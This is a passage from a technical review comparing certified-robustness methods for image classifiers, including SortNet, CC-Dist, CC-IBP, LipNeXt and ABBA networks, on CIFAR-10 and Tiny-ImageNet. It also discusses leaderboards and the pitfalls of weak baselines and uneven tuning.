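| Method | ℓ∞ budget 2/255 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 68.1% / 56.2% | 48.9% / 35.0% |
| CC-IBP | 79.5% / 63.5% | 54.5% / 35.4% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% |
| SortNet | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% |

SortNet is a 1-Lipschitz network in the ℓ∞ norm. It extends ℓ∞-distance networks, whose units compute ‖x − w‖∞ + b, the distance from the input x to a learned point w plus a bias b. Moving x changes its distance to w by at most the distance moved, so each unit is 1-Lipschitz for any w. A SortNet unit sorts the absolute differences between its inputs and a learned point, then takes a weighted sum in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest difference gives the ℓ∞-distance unit.

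At 8/255, SortNet leads CC-Dist by 4.9 points, and De Palma notes that generated training images improve SortNet further. The newer ReLU methods have raised clean accuracy at this budget by about six points over IBP, but certified accuracy by only half a point. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation there. At 2/255, SortNet trails CC-Dist by 7.7 points. It also trails on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, with 18.2% against 27.9%.

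SortNet's lead doesn't extend to networks that are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm. To guarantee robustness at 2/255 in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, LipNeXt must be certified at an ℓ2 radius of about 111/255. The largest LipNeXt network certifies 55.8% of images at 108/255, so its converted score at 2/255 in ℓ∞ is at most 55.8%, below CC-Dist's 64.6%. This comparison puts LipNeXt at a disadvantage because Hu and colleagues trained it for ℓ2 changes, but it is the only one possible with the published certificates.

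The networks also differ in how long they take to verify. From a sample of 500 images, De Palma estimates that verifying a CC-Dist network on the whole CIFAR-10 test set takes about 30 hours at 2/255 and 3 hours at 8/255. SortNet needs one forward pass per image. De Palma also repeated his training six times, which shows how much of a gain could be due to chance variation between runs. At 2/255, average certified accuracy was 64.43% (±0.24 points) for CC-Dist and 63.51% (±0.25) for CC-IBP. At 8/255, the two methods were indistinguishable.

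### Shared leaderboards and benchmarks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack. It fixes the test images, the attack and the budget, which for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2, but doesn't limit network size. Its rules exclude classifiers with random components, including those that use randomized smoothing. A 1-Lipschitz network can enter, but its main advantage, provable robustness, doesn't affect its rank. One such network, the BRONet that Lai and colleagues attacked, kept 62.6% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 108/255 and would probably score lower at RobustBench's larger budget of 0.5.

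Li and colleagues maintain a leaderboard with their survey that groups certified accuracies by dataset, norm and perturbation budget. The survey covers verification, smoothing and Lipschitz methods, so readers can compare different kinds of proof. However, the scores come from the original papers, so networks in neighbouring rows may differ in size, training data, the compute needed to run them and the number of test images.

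In CTBench (2024), Mao and colleagues controlled for differences in training. They retrained, under the same conditions, ℓ∞ methods based on interval and related bounds, and tuned each one carefully. They found that much of the published advantage of newer methods disappeared once the older ones were tuned equally well. CTBench doesn't cover smoothing or ℓ2 certificates.

ABBA and other non-negative networks are probably absent from all three. RobustBench uses none of the datasets on which Neacșu tested image classifiers. The survey's leaderboard includes MNIST, but an entry needs a certified accuracy at a stated perturbation size, which her thesis summary doesn't give. CTBench also includes MNIST, but it compares ways of training ordinary ReLU networks.

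### Small datasets and weak baselines

Beating adversarial training on MNIST is little evidence that a network will do so on CIFAR-10. The ranking of SortNet and CC-Dist reverses between two perturbation budgets on the same dataset, so a ranking is even less likely to hold across datasets. The rounding shortcut that works on MNIST is another reason to doubt that results there will carry over.

The results of adversarial training also depend heavily on the size of the network and the amount of training data. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, De Palma's seven-layer teacher scored 41.6% under AutoAttack, while the much larger network of Bartoldson and colleagues scored about 74%, although the dataset, norm, budget and kind of evidence were the same. A new defence that scored 55% would be 13 points above the first network and 19 below the second, and a paper could truthfully report either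 result as a comparison with adversarial training.

Comparing methods on the same small network is reasonable because differences in the results then come from the method and not from the network's size. De Palma chose the same seven-layer design for teacher and student, and Neacșu claims excellent performance only for small models. Such tests are useful to someone who has to fit a classifier into a cheap device, where a network with hundreds of millions of parameters is no use and smoothing could take ten minutes per picture. A certified network that only matches an adversarially trained one under attack also has the advantage of its certificates.

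A fair comparison needs careful tuning of each method as well as networks of equal size, because tuning can matter as much as the method. On Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, the best earlier result from the family of losses that includes CC-IBP had a clean accuracy of 38.7% and a certified accuracy of 26.2%. De Palma retuned CC-IBP, mainly by lowering α, and reports 41.3% and 26.5% for it, against 43.8% and 27.9% for CC-Dist. About half of the gain in clean accuracy from the earlier result to CC-Dist therefore came from better settings for an old method, and a comparison with the earlier result alone would have made CC-Dist's contribution look about twice as large.

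He chose the settings using the same images he used for the final scores, which tends to make the scores slightly too high. He argues that the comparison still treats all the methods alike, because earlier papers in this field did the same. This is true only if each method had a similar number of attempts at choosing its settings.

The same concern applies to comparisons of ABBA networks with adversarial training and TRADES. Neacșu trained ABBA networks with several Lipschitz bounds, which in effect searches the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A fair comparison would also train TRADES with several values of β, its weight on robustness, and run adversarial training with several training budgets.
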